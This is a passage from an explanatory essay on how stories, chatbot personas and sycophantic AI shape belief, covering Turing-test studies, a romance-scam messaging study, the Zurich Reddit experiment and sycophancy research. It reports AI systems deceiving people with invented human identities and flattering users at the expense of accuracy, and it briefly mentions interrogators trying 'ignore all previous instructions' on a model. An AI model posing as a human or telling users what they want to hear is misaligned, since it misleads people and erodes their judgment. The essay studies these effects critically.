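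The fourth experiment, with 258 students, used a milder story, "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe and neither will kill the other. This time, looking for hard words lowered transportation from 63.8 to 59.0 on a scale from 15 to 105. The students who looked for them also agreed less with the values the story implies, for example that people should lay down their lives for their best friends. They averaged 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for those who read the story normally and 4.50 for those who had read an unrelated story or none.

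This is better evidence than the correlations, but it is weakened by the fact that the readers who hunted for words remembered the story slightly less well. Green and Brock allowed for this in two ways, and with one of them the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant.

### Imagery, identification and objections

Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, had 77 people either read or watch excerpts from three Disney stories. People who said they formed only faint mental pictures were more absorbed by the films (5.31 on a seven-point scale) than by the texts (4.19). The medium made no reliable difference for people with vivid imaginations. Absorption therefore seems to depend on how vivid the pictures are, whether they come from the film or the reader's imagination. It is less clear whether imagery and feeling are separate steps in changing an attitude.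 When Green and Brock scored the thinking, emotion and imagery parts of their questionnaire separately, none consistently predicted beliefs, although the full scale did.

In the Disney experiment, Isberner and colleagues tested whether a strong heroine would raise people's confidence that they could cope with difficulties. Half of the participants got heroines who stand up for themselves, such as Pocahontas, and half got passive ones, such as Cinderella. Among highly absorbed participants, confidence rose by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale after the strong heroines and fell by 0.05 after the passive ones. Less absorbed participants showed no such difference. But the test of whether absorption mattered fell just short of significance, and identification made no reliable difference.

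In a second experiment, 56 people watched the same 23-minute film about a man born without arms or legs who becomes a circus star. Half first read a review praising the film, and the rest read one criticizing it. Those who read the praise were more absorbed and identified more with the hero. Their belief that they controlled their own lives rose by 0.28 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.06 in the other group. Confidence in their ability to cope, measured on a coarser scale than in the first experiment, rose by less than 0.1 in both groups.

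The reviews are a clever method because they leave the film unchanged, but they changed both absorption and identification, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The reviews may also have influenced the answers directly, since people who have just read that a film is touching may be more inclined to feel inspired by it. Anneke de Graaf and colleagues came closer to isolating identification in 2012. They told each reader the same story from the viewpoint of one of two characters with opposing goals, and readers' attitudes leaned towards that character.

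The evidence that absorbed readers raise fewer objections is mostly correlational. In their second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through "Murder at the Mall" and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average and the less absorbed half about 11. Absorption may have kept readers from noticing problems, or noticing problems may have kept them from becoming absorbed. The sample was too small to test whether having fewer objections explained the change in beliefs. Green and Appel (2024) still describe reduced resistance as a possible result of absorption.

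### How large the effect is

According to *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, some early experiments found that stories persuaded people, while others found no effect or even a shift away from the story's views. Braddock and Dillard pooled this research in 2016 and found that stories move beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the views they express. The average correlations were between about .17 and .23, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.4 SD between equal-sized groups who did and did not get the story. The gap was about the same size in Green and Brock's fourth experiment, which compared everyone who read the story with everyone who did not.

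The other large meta-analysis, *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), instead tested what makes people absorbed in a story and how absorption affects them. It combined 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles. Van Laer and colleagues describe absorption as leading to changes in feelings, beliefs, attitudes and intentions. But a link between absorption and belief does not show how much a story changes the average reader's beliefs, since many readers may be bored.

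More recent reviews are cautious about practical uses. *It Happened to Me and It's Serious* notes that the effects in meta-analyses vary significantly. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* says the evidence on using stories to correct false beliefs is inconclusive. Studies with good results often compared a story with no correction, so a plain factual correction might have worked as well. *Exploring the Use of Storytelling in Vaccination* covers 110 studies. Seventeen of them relied on the theory of narrative persuasion, but it was often unclear from the reporting how far researchers had tested the theories they used.

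### What changes when readers think a story is true

Green and Brock told some readers that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. In one experiment, they told some readers that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not affect absorption and had no consistent effect on beliefs, possibly because many students could not say afterwards which label they had seen. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore had students confirm the label before they began reading. Nearly all of them then remembered it, but it still had no effect.

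Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, repeated the comparison online with Dutch readers aged 12 to 93, of whom 1,742 completed every task. Each person read one short story, with an introduction saying either that the author wrote about real events in his life or that he made his stories up. The two groups took equally long to read, felt equally immersed and did equally well at recognising pictures of scenes from the story. Earlier experiments had found that people read a text faster when they thought it came from a newspaper instead of a novel. Hartung and colleagues suggest that those readers were responding to what they expected of newspapers and novels rather than to whether the text was true. They did not measure attitudes, so the study shows only that the label leaves the experience of reading unchanged.

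Labeling a message as fact or fiction may matter more when someone is openly arguing. In two experiments reported in *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling* (2006), Chung, Garst and colleagues gave 392 students a speech and described it as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Students seemed to examine the speech more critically when they thought it was real, but it was about equally persuasive either way.

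### A conspiracy story that persuaded nobody

*These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) tested whether a popular series about government plots makes its viewers more suspicious. Participants watched an episode of *The X-Files* in which the agents Mulder and Scully uncover a worldwide elite that uses alien technology to take over the United States. Half of them answered questions about conspiracies before watching and half afterwards. One question was whether some groups secretly possess extremely advanced military technology.

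In the first study, 78 Belgians watched the whole episode. Those who answered after watching believed slightly less in conspiracies (4.35 on a seven-point scale) than those who answered before (4.83), although the difference could have been due to chance. In the second study, 166 people in Britain read a summary and watched the last eight minutes, and the two groups gave almost the same answers. Nera and colleagues combined the studies and calculated that the results were 20 times more likely if the episode had no effect than if it increased belief. That figure depends on the effect size they assumed in advance. They had planned the second study to detect an effect of 0.4 SD, so it could easily have missed an effect half that size. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the average in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis.

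Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, objects that the studies did not measure any participant's beliefs both before and after the episode. Those who answered before watching may by chance have been more suspicious from the start, which would have hidden a real effect. This is possible in the first study but less likely in the second, where the researchers allowed for each person's general tendency to believe in conspiracies. Studies that did find an effect have used the same design. One found that Oliver Stone's film *JFK* changed viewers' beliefs about the Kennedy assassination, and another found that *Camino*, a film critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, made viewers more negative about religion.

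A better explanation may be that viewers found the episode implausible. Stone presented *JFK* as the product of serious research, and *Camino* shows a family whose religious principles interfere with their daughter's cancer treatment. In the British study, viewers rated the alien part of the plot only 3.3 out of 7 for being based on fact. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at a college reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it.

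Nera and colleagues add that many people look down on conspiracy theories, and that the episode mostly asserts its theory without good arguments. The characters could also have influenced viewers in opposite directions. Mulder believes in the conspiracy, while Scully doubts it. Participants in the Belgian study who were more inclined to believe in conspiracies tended to identify with Mulder, but a sceptical viewer could be fully absorbed in the episode while agreeing with Scully. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

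The one reliable connection the studies found was that people who already believed in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, apparently because they found it more plausible and coherent. A study that only correlates absorption with belief therefore can't show that absorption changes beliefs, because agreeing with a story may be what makes it absorbing.

### One-sided attachment to media figures

Viewers can also become attached to a character without sharing the character's viewpoint. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this kind of attachment in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956). They were thinking mainly of hosts and announcers who appear at the same time every week and chat to the camera as if to a friend. Regular viewers come to feel that they know such a performer, and they respond inwardly to the remarks and jokes. Horton and Wohl called this a para-social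 relationship.

The relationship is one-sided because the performer does not know the viewer and controls everything in it except whether the viewer keeps watching. A companion app such as Nora, by contrast, responds to its user. Horton and Wohl thought the attachment added to ordinary social life for most people. They did not consider it unhealthy in itself and worried mainly about people for whom it replaced other company.

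A viewer who identifies with a detective wants to catch the murderer, while one with a para-social attachment wants to spend another evening with the detective and may give the detective's opinions as much weight as a friend's. There is less evidence for this influence than for the attachment itself. Green and Brock found that absorbed readers liked the characters Katie and Joan more, but this liking explained the change in only one of the beliefs they measured, that crime doesn't pay.

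### Reasoning from invented cases

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people treat invented events as if they had observed them. His main example is discussions of artificial intelligence, which keep returning to films such as *The Terminator*. The participants know the film is fiction, but they still use it as a precedent, asking how to prevent the disaster it depicts or why the real one would be different.

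An event is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a screenwriter is 90% likely to write about rebellious machines whether or not real machines would rebel, because rebellion makes a good film. The film is then not evidence about real machines. Yudkowsky adds that a story follows one detailed course of events, whereas a forecaster has to divide confidence among many. The details make the story feel more likely, although each one lowers the probability that everything will happen as described.

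Some of the experiments fit his argument. The circus star succeeded because a scriptwriter decided that he would, yet the viewers who had read the favourable review were more convinced afterwards that they controlled their own lives. Other results fit less well. The *X-Files* viewers did not treat its plot as a precedent, so people do not do this with every story. The murder of Katie really happened, but one stabbing, included in a book for what it shows about dying, is almost no evidence of how often stabbings happen in malls. A reader who concludes that malls are dangerous is generalising from one vivid case, and that is much the same mistake whether the text is labelled a newspaper report or a short story.

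The argument also does not apply to everything in a story. Walsh and colleagues imagine a fictional character, Hannah, who wants to start a dog-walking business. She finds the registration form online, gets the documents she needs from her bank and sends in her application. Readers can learn from her how to register a company if the writer followed the real procedure, as Byatt followed the historical record on the Fabian Society. Readers therefore have to ask whether the writer based each part of a story on facts, as is often the case with a procedure, or chose it to suit the plot, as is often the case with an ending.

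Some changes of attitude do not depend on evidence about what usually happens. "Two Were Left" may lead readers to value loyalty more without giving them any false idea of how starving dogs behave. Walsh and colleagues argue that fiction can also show people ways of living that nobody around them has tried. A Brazilian viewer who relied on the soap operas to judge how many children other women had would have been badly wrong. She could still have learned that a woman might choose to have one child or none, though the scriptwriters decided whether the characters who did so were happy.

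## How a program comes to be taken for a person, or treated as one

Unlike a soap-opera character, a program can answer someone who is fond of it. People who talk to programs make two different errors. The first is to mistake the program for a person, as when a woman on a dating site thinks she is writing to a dentist in Leeds but is writing to a program. She would probably stop if someone corrected her. The second is to respond to a program as if it were a person while knowing that it isn't. A man who apologises to a chatbot called Nora for being late has no false belief to correct, because he already knows that Nora is software.

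### How ELIZA produced its replies

People were already responding to programs in this way in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes a program that answered typed sentences without any representation of what they meant. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords from a list, in which some words outrank others.
2. It tries the patterns stored with the keyword until one fits. One pattern for "you" is: any words, then "you", then any words, then "me".
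3. The pattern cuts the sentence into parts. "It seems that you hate me" becomes "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. A rule stored with the pattern builds the reply. This one drops the opening, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and puts a stock phrase in front.

The result is "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work equally well with a nonsense verb in place of "hate".

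If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark or reused something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user describing a timid father types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA prints a question about whether this is connected with the boyfriend who made the user come to the session, a detail from the start of the conversation. The program had only retrieved a stored sentence, but the question reads like a therapist's insight.

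Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes entirely from the speaker, who also credits the listener with background knowledge and an ability to reason. People in ordinary conversation likewise look for a reading that makes a remark relevant, and ELIZA's users found such readings even though nobody had intended them.

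Weizenbaum also reported that a few users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. A better-known story about his secretary is second-hand and doesn't show that she took ELIZA for a person. The chatbot designer Richard Wallace, quoted on a page at Seton Hill University, says she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs of everyone's conversations. Wallace presents this as a simple program deceiving a naive user, but she could have been angry about the loss of privacy, as people are when someone reads their diary.

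### Politeness to computers, and who sees a mind in a machine

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know the rules make no sense there. In their best-known experiment, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. Those who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings than those who answered on another computer or on paper, just as people are kinder when a teacher asks for feedback face to face. Afterwards they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that they were on a team with a computer. Those people thought the computer's advice was better and followed it more.

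These computers had no face, name or life story, so the results seemed to show that a machine needs very few human features for people to treat it socially. The effect may since have faded. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and reported in 2023 that people no longer judged a desktop computer more kindly when it asked about itself. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. People may still respond this way to chatbots, which are newer and far more like people, but the original studies alone can't establish that they do.

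Nass and Reeves also left open why some people respond more strongly than others. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to things that are not human. It has three factors:

- **What comes to mind.** People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they reason from that knowledge when a thing looks or acts like a person.
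- **The wish to understand and predict.** Someone whose computer keeps crashing may say that it hates Mondays, since an intention at least offers an explanation.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact are more inclined to find it elsewhere.

All three apply to Nora. The app writes fluently about its day, the man who uses it understands little of how it works, and he talks to it in the evenings, when he may be alone.

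The first evidence for the third factor came from small studies in which lonely people attributed more human traits to gadgets and pets. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2016 and also found a link with loneliness, though anxiety about close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better. Asking people to think about someone close to them reduced their anthropomorphism. This part of the theory has therefore held up better than the politeness result, but it only explains who is inclined to see a mind in a machine. It doesn't explain whether they then believe what the machine tells them.

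### Can people tell when they are trying to?

Unlike the woman on the dating site, people in a Turing test are looking for a program. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the human, and then says which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two experiments of this kind with five-minute conversations. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a third with fifteen-minute conversations.

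In the five-minute experiments, 126 students and 158 online workers took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator talked to a human witness and a program at the same time on a split screen. Every AI model was told to convince the interrogator that it was human, and some were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The figures below show how often interrogators chose the program as the human, where guessing would give 50%.

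| Program | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not reliably beat ELIZA, a program almost sixty years older. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen chose the persona because it did best among five prompts in a pilot study, so a typical persona might do worse.

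A program could score 73% against real people because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and programs behave. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. The real people might also have done better if they, like the program, had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did so, however, and those who did may already have been better judges. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted success.

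### Do longer conversations help?

Extra time seems to help little. In the fifteen-minute experiment, 205 online workers exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still did no better than chance against either model. They took LLaMa for the human 56% of the time, and the fairest comparison is with the online workers in the five-minute version, who did so 65% of the time. The extra time may have helped somewhat, but a drop of that size could be due to chance. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions and tried to pick out the human ones, and the length of the discussion again made no significant difference.

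Other recent tests changed the language or the medium. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in which Finnish language and culture were expected to give the model trouble. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges could not decide. Speech seems to have been harder to imitate, at least early in the year. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. But in October, according to the Chinese news report *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (上观新闻, 2026), the company Tavus announced that 26 of 54 people (48%) had taken its new video model for a real person in one-minute calls, compared with 2.4% for its previous system. Tavus was testing its own product, and the calls were very short.

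In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether friends and colleagues could tell a member of the research team from a system built to imitate that person from ten years of their messages. Twenty of them each talked for up to ten minutes with the real person and the system, and 13 correctly identified the person. In ten other rounds, the system competed with a friend who was imitating the same person, and interrogators chose the system seven times. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, but the samples are so small that the friends could have been fairly good at the task without the study showing it. The game also gave players a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to keep them from asking questions that a suspicious friend would ask outside the laboratory, like what they had given each other for a birthday.

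### What a language model does when it plays a character

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, based on the conversation so far, then selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. If the text opens with a description of a shy student who likes video games, the model will probably continue with things such a student might write. In a 2023 article, *Role play with large language models*, Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend describing this as role play, so that people can use everyday words such as "knows" and "wants" about the character without assuming that the model has the character's beliefs and desires.

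The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor has a life outside the part and usually settles on one version of the character. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show the difference. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object before answering questions, but a model may not have chosen one even if it generates a statement that it has. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the new answer may be a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the model as maintaining many possible characters and narrowing them down as the conversation continues.

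The model makes up Nora's childhood in the same way. The developer's description may mention only a lake. When the man asks whether there was a jetty, the model produces a likely answer, perhaps that there was one and Nora's brother fell off it. That answer is now part of the text, so later answers tend to agree with it. A month later, Nora may mention the brother without being asked, if the app has stored the detail and supplies it to the model again.

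The man knows nothing about Nora's brother except what Nora has told him, so he can only check whether the story is consistent. This is a reasonable test of a person, because liars have to remember what they said and often contradict themselves. A program that rereads the conversation before each reply passes easily, so consistency is much weaker evidence of honesty from a program than from a person. Whether a program that invents a brother is lying depends on what lying requires.

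### A week of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people exchange messages with a program for days without suspecting that it is one. The study concerned romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, messaged two partners for a week. They thought both were people, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

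The volunteers trusted the program more than the human, especially on questions about emotional trust. They sent the program between 70% and 80% of their messages. Of the 22 volunteers, about ten (46%) installed the app the program suggested, while about four (18%) installed the one the human suggested. Some of that gap may reflect which app people wanted, since one partner recommended a productivity tool and the other a puzzle. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they may have been less persistent at the task than a program or a professional criminal.

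Some volunteers briefly wondered whether the program was human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. When it forgot someone's name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. Yet after the researchers revealed that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one could have seen something coming. That may explain why the answer seemed obvious afterwards, but not why it was right. If the messages had contained no clues, about 11 of the 22 would have guessed correctly. The volunteers had apparently picked up enough evidence during the week but did not use it because it had not occurred to them that either partner might be a program. Levine's theory of a default to trust would predict this. People can therefore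 miss a program in ordinary life for a different reason than in a Turing test. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were trying to identify the program but could not do so in a few minutes.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts, after reviewing them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

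Members of the forum can give an award to a comment that changes their view, and the team counted these awards. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to the team's draft paper, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. An award records what someone said at the time, so it does not show whether the change lasted. The design also makes it hard to tell what persuaded people. When the AI posed as a trauma counsellor, for example, readers may have been responding to its argument or to the professional experience it falsely claimed.

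Nobody on the forum flagged the accounts during the experiment, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025). This suggests that members took the accounts for people, but some may have thought a comment read like AI and scrolled past it, and the team did not ask members whether they had suspected anything.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after the researchers had collected their data, and made it public in April 2025. They called it psychological manipulation. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI, and nobody had consented. The moderators also argued that people who come to discuss their opinions with other people deserve a place to do so, and they denied that the experiment was necessary. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports their point that OpenAI had tested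 persuasion with material from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

The researchers replied that they had ethics approval, were studying a real threat, and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university later promised to review how it assesses such studies, and the team decided not to publish.

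The researchers have a point that asking for consent would have changed what they were studying, since people read differently when they know a program wrote some of the comments. OpenAI's method can measure how persuasive a text is, but not whether forum users would notice that a program wrote it. The Zurich team did not measure that properly either. The false account of surviving sexual assault seems to me the hardest part to defend, because the team's question did not require it. The team could have tested AI arguments without invented biographies, and would then have learned more about the arguments.

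### Does it help to be thought human?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of an argument depended on who people thought was making it. Each of 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. A chatbot, introduced as either an AI or an "expert", then argued against it with facts. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human style of writing made a significant difference.

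In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people who saw the "expert" label clearly referred to the expert as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those who took the expert for a human changed their minds no more than those who suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when people thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, although the messages came from the same model with the same instructions. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, reasoning that people feel less need to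 save face in front of a machine. These results count against the idea that people respond to a chatbot just as they would to a person.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people personally, or that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier study. Part of the gap may also come from their removal of 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This left about 180 people in that group, who may have been more trusting in general, while the researchers had no comparable reason to remove anyone from the AI group. If the 87 did not change their minds at all, including them would make the group's average fall about 9 points, close to the AI group's 7. If they changed as much as the AI group did, the average fall would be 11. The researchers found that the excluded people had similar starting beliefs, ages and education, but did not report how much their beliefs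 changed.

Chatbots can evidently persuade people who know they are talking to an AI, so labelling them would leave much of their influence intact. They may still be more persuasive on subjects like health when people think they are human. But neither experiment tested what the Reddit accounts did, which was to argue from invented personal experience. A journalist or unnamed expert who lists facts about vaccines is asking the listener to weigh those facts, whereas someone who argues as a survivor of an assault is offering the experience itself as evidence. The argument loses that evidence once the reader learns that the person doesn't exist.

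## How agreement and affection from a chatbot lower a user's guard

The chatbots that debated conspiracy theories argued against people's beliefs, but in ordinary use chatbots more often agree with the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. This tendency may make people less careful, because an agreeable reply gives them no reason to check it.

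Suppose the man who talks to Nora is angry with his sister for missing their father's birthday. Their conversations might develop as follows:

1. He writes that his sister is selfish.
2. Nora's reply tells him that he has every right to be hurt.
3. The reply matches what he already thought, so it seems fair, and he comes to regard Nora as a good judge of such things.
4. He becomes more certain that his sister was in the wrong.
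5. The next evening he writes that she has always been selfish, and Nora's reply takes that as its starting point.

Checking a chatbot's claims against what they already believe gives users little protection when the chatbot repeats their own views. Agreement also looks like goodwill. Experiments have tested whether flattery increases users' trust and confidence, but the evidence that people then take their beliefs further comes mostly from the chat logs of people who developed delusions.

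### How true statements can raise confidence too far

Nora can mislead the man without saying anything false, by ignoring something he mentioned earlier, such as his sister working nights.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied one-sided feedback with 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule. In a typical puzzle of this kind, someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers rising by two", but the real rule is any rising numbers. An agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, which is truthful because those numbers fit the real rule too.

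Suppose that one in ten of the sequences allowed by the real rule also fits the guess. If an example that fits the guess came up at random, it would be ten times as likely under the guess as under the real rule. Someone who was 50% confident in the guess should then become 91% confident, and 99% after a second such example. But a chatbot that picks examples to match the guess would offer the same ones whichever rule was right, so they are not evidence for either rule, and it is a mistake to treat them as random. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to favour what they already believe.

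According to United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues implies that an agreeable chatbot can drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion. This kind of model can show only that this is possible, not how often it happens to real users.

### Why training on approval rewards agreement

A chatbot can become agreeable without anyone intending it. Developers often have a model generate two answers to the same question, ask people which they prefer, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. If people choose the more agreeable answer even slightly more often, many thousands of these comparisons will push the model towards agreement. This isn't deception in the sense used here, since nobody was trying to make users believe something false, but that defence is weaker once a developer knows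 about the problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update for being too sycophantic.

Users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, but only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time under this pressure, the default version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. But users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. They rated the default and the sycophantic versions about equally.

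Those users were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to notice how easily the sycophantic version gave up correct answers. Their ratings still show why approval is a poor guide to accuracy. The ratings also suggest that a developer gains little by making a model more sycophantic than it already is. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. They also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

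### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's members had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, GPT-4o excused someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins.

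Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their lives.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot had disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people have less fixed opinions about a quarrel they have only just read about. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of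 the rest.

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it had only endorsed their own account. People who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly influenced by its agreement, which supports the loop's step from trust to confidence. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes an earlier version of the paper, which reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The later version added an experiment in which some participants were told that a human had written the reply. These participants rated the reply more highly, but it changed their view of the dispute no more than the same reply did when labelled as AI.

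The comparison overstates the effect of agreement alone, because the other chatbot openly disapproved. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. This complicates the experiment, and it also matters in practice because someone describing a quarrel may take any reply that does not object as support.

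### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a better baseline. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the chatbot affirmed their view on gun control, challenged it, discussed gun control without special instructions, or chatted about cats and dogs. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), further experiments with 1,019 and 1,183 people used other models and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

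A sycophantic chatbot made users' attitudes more extreme by 2.7 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.0, while a disagreeable one made attitudes less extreme by 2.3 points. These changes are small, though they came from a single short conversation. Iyer reports that GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Users considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

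One experiment tested the effects of facts and praise separately by comparing chatbots that supported their position with facts to chatbots that only affirmed or disagreed. Attitudes became more extreme when a sycophantic chatbot supplied facts that favoured the user's side, as Batista and Griffiths's account of one-sided examples would predict. Praise made the conversation more enjoyable but did little to change opinions. A user who distrusts compliments may therefore still be swayed by one-sided facts.

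People recognise sycophancy in other people's conversations. In the experiments by Rehani and colleagues, 877 people read chats between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". They gave higher scores to chatbots that researchers had made sycophantic, and also found the higher-scoring chatbots more empathetic. They tended to think badly of chatbots that seemed eager to please and well of enthusiastic ones, while uncritical agreement had mixed effects. Unlike the man writing about his sister, these readers had no stake in the conversation and knew from the questions what to look for.

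### What happens against a neutral chatbot

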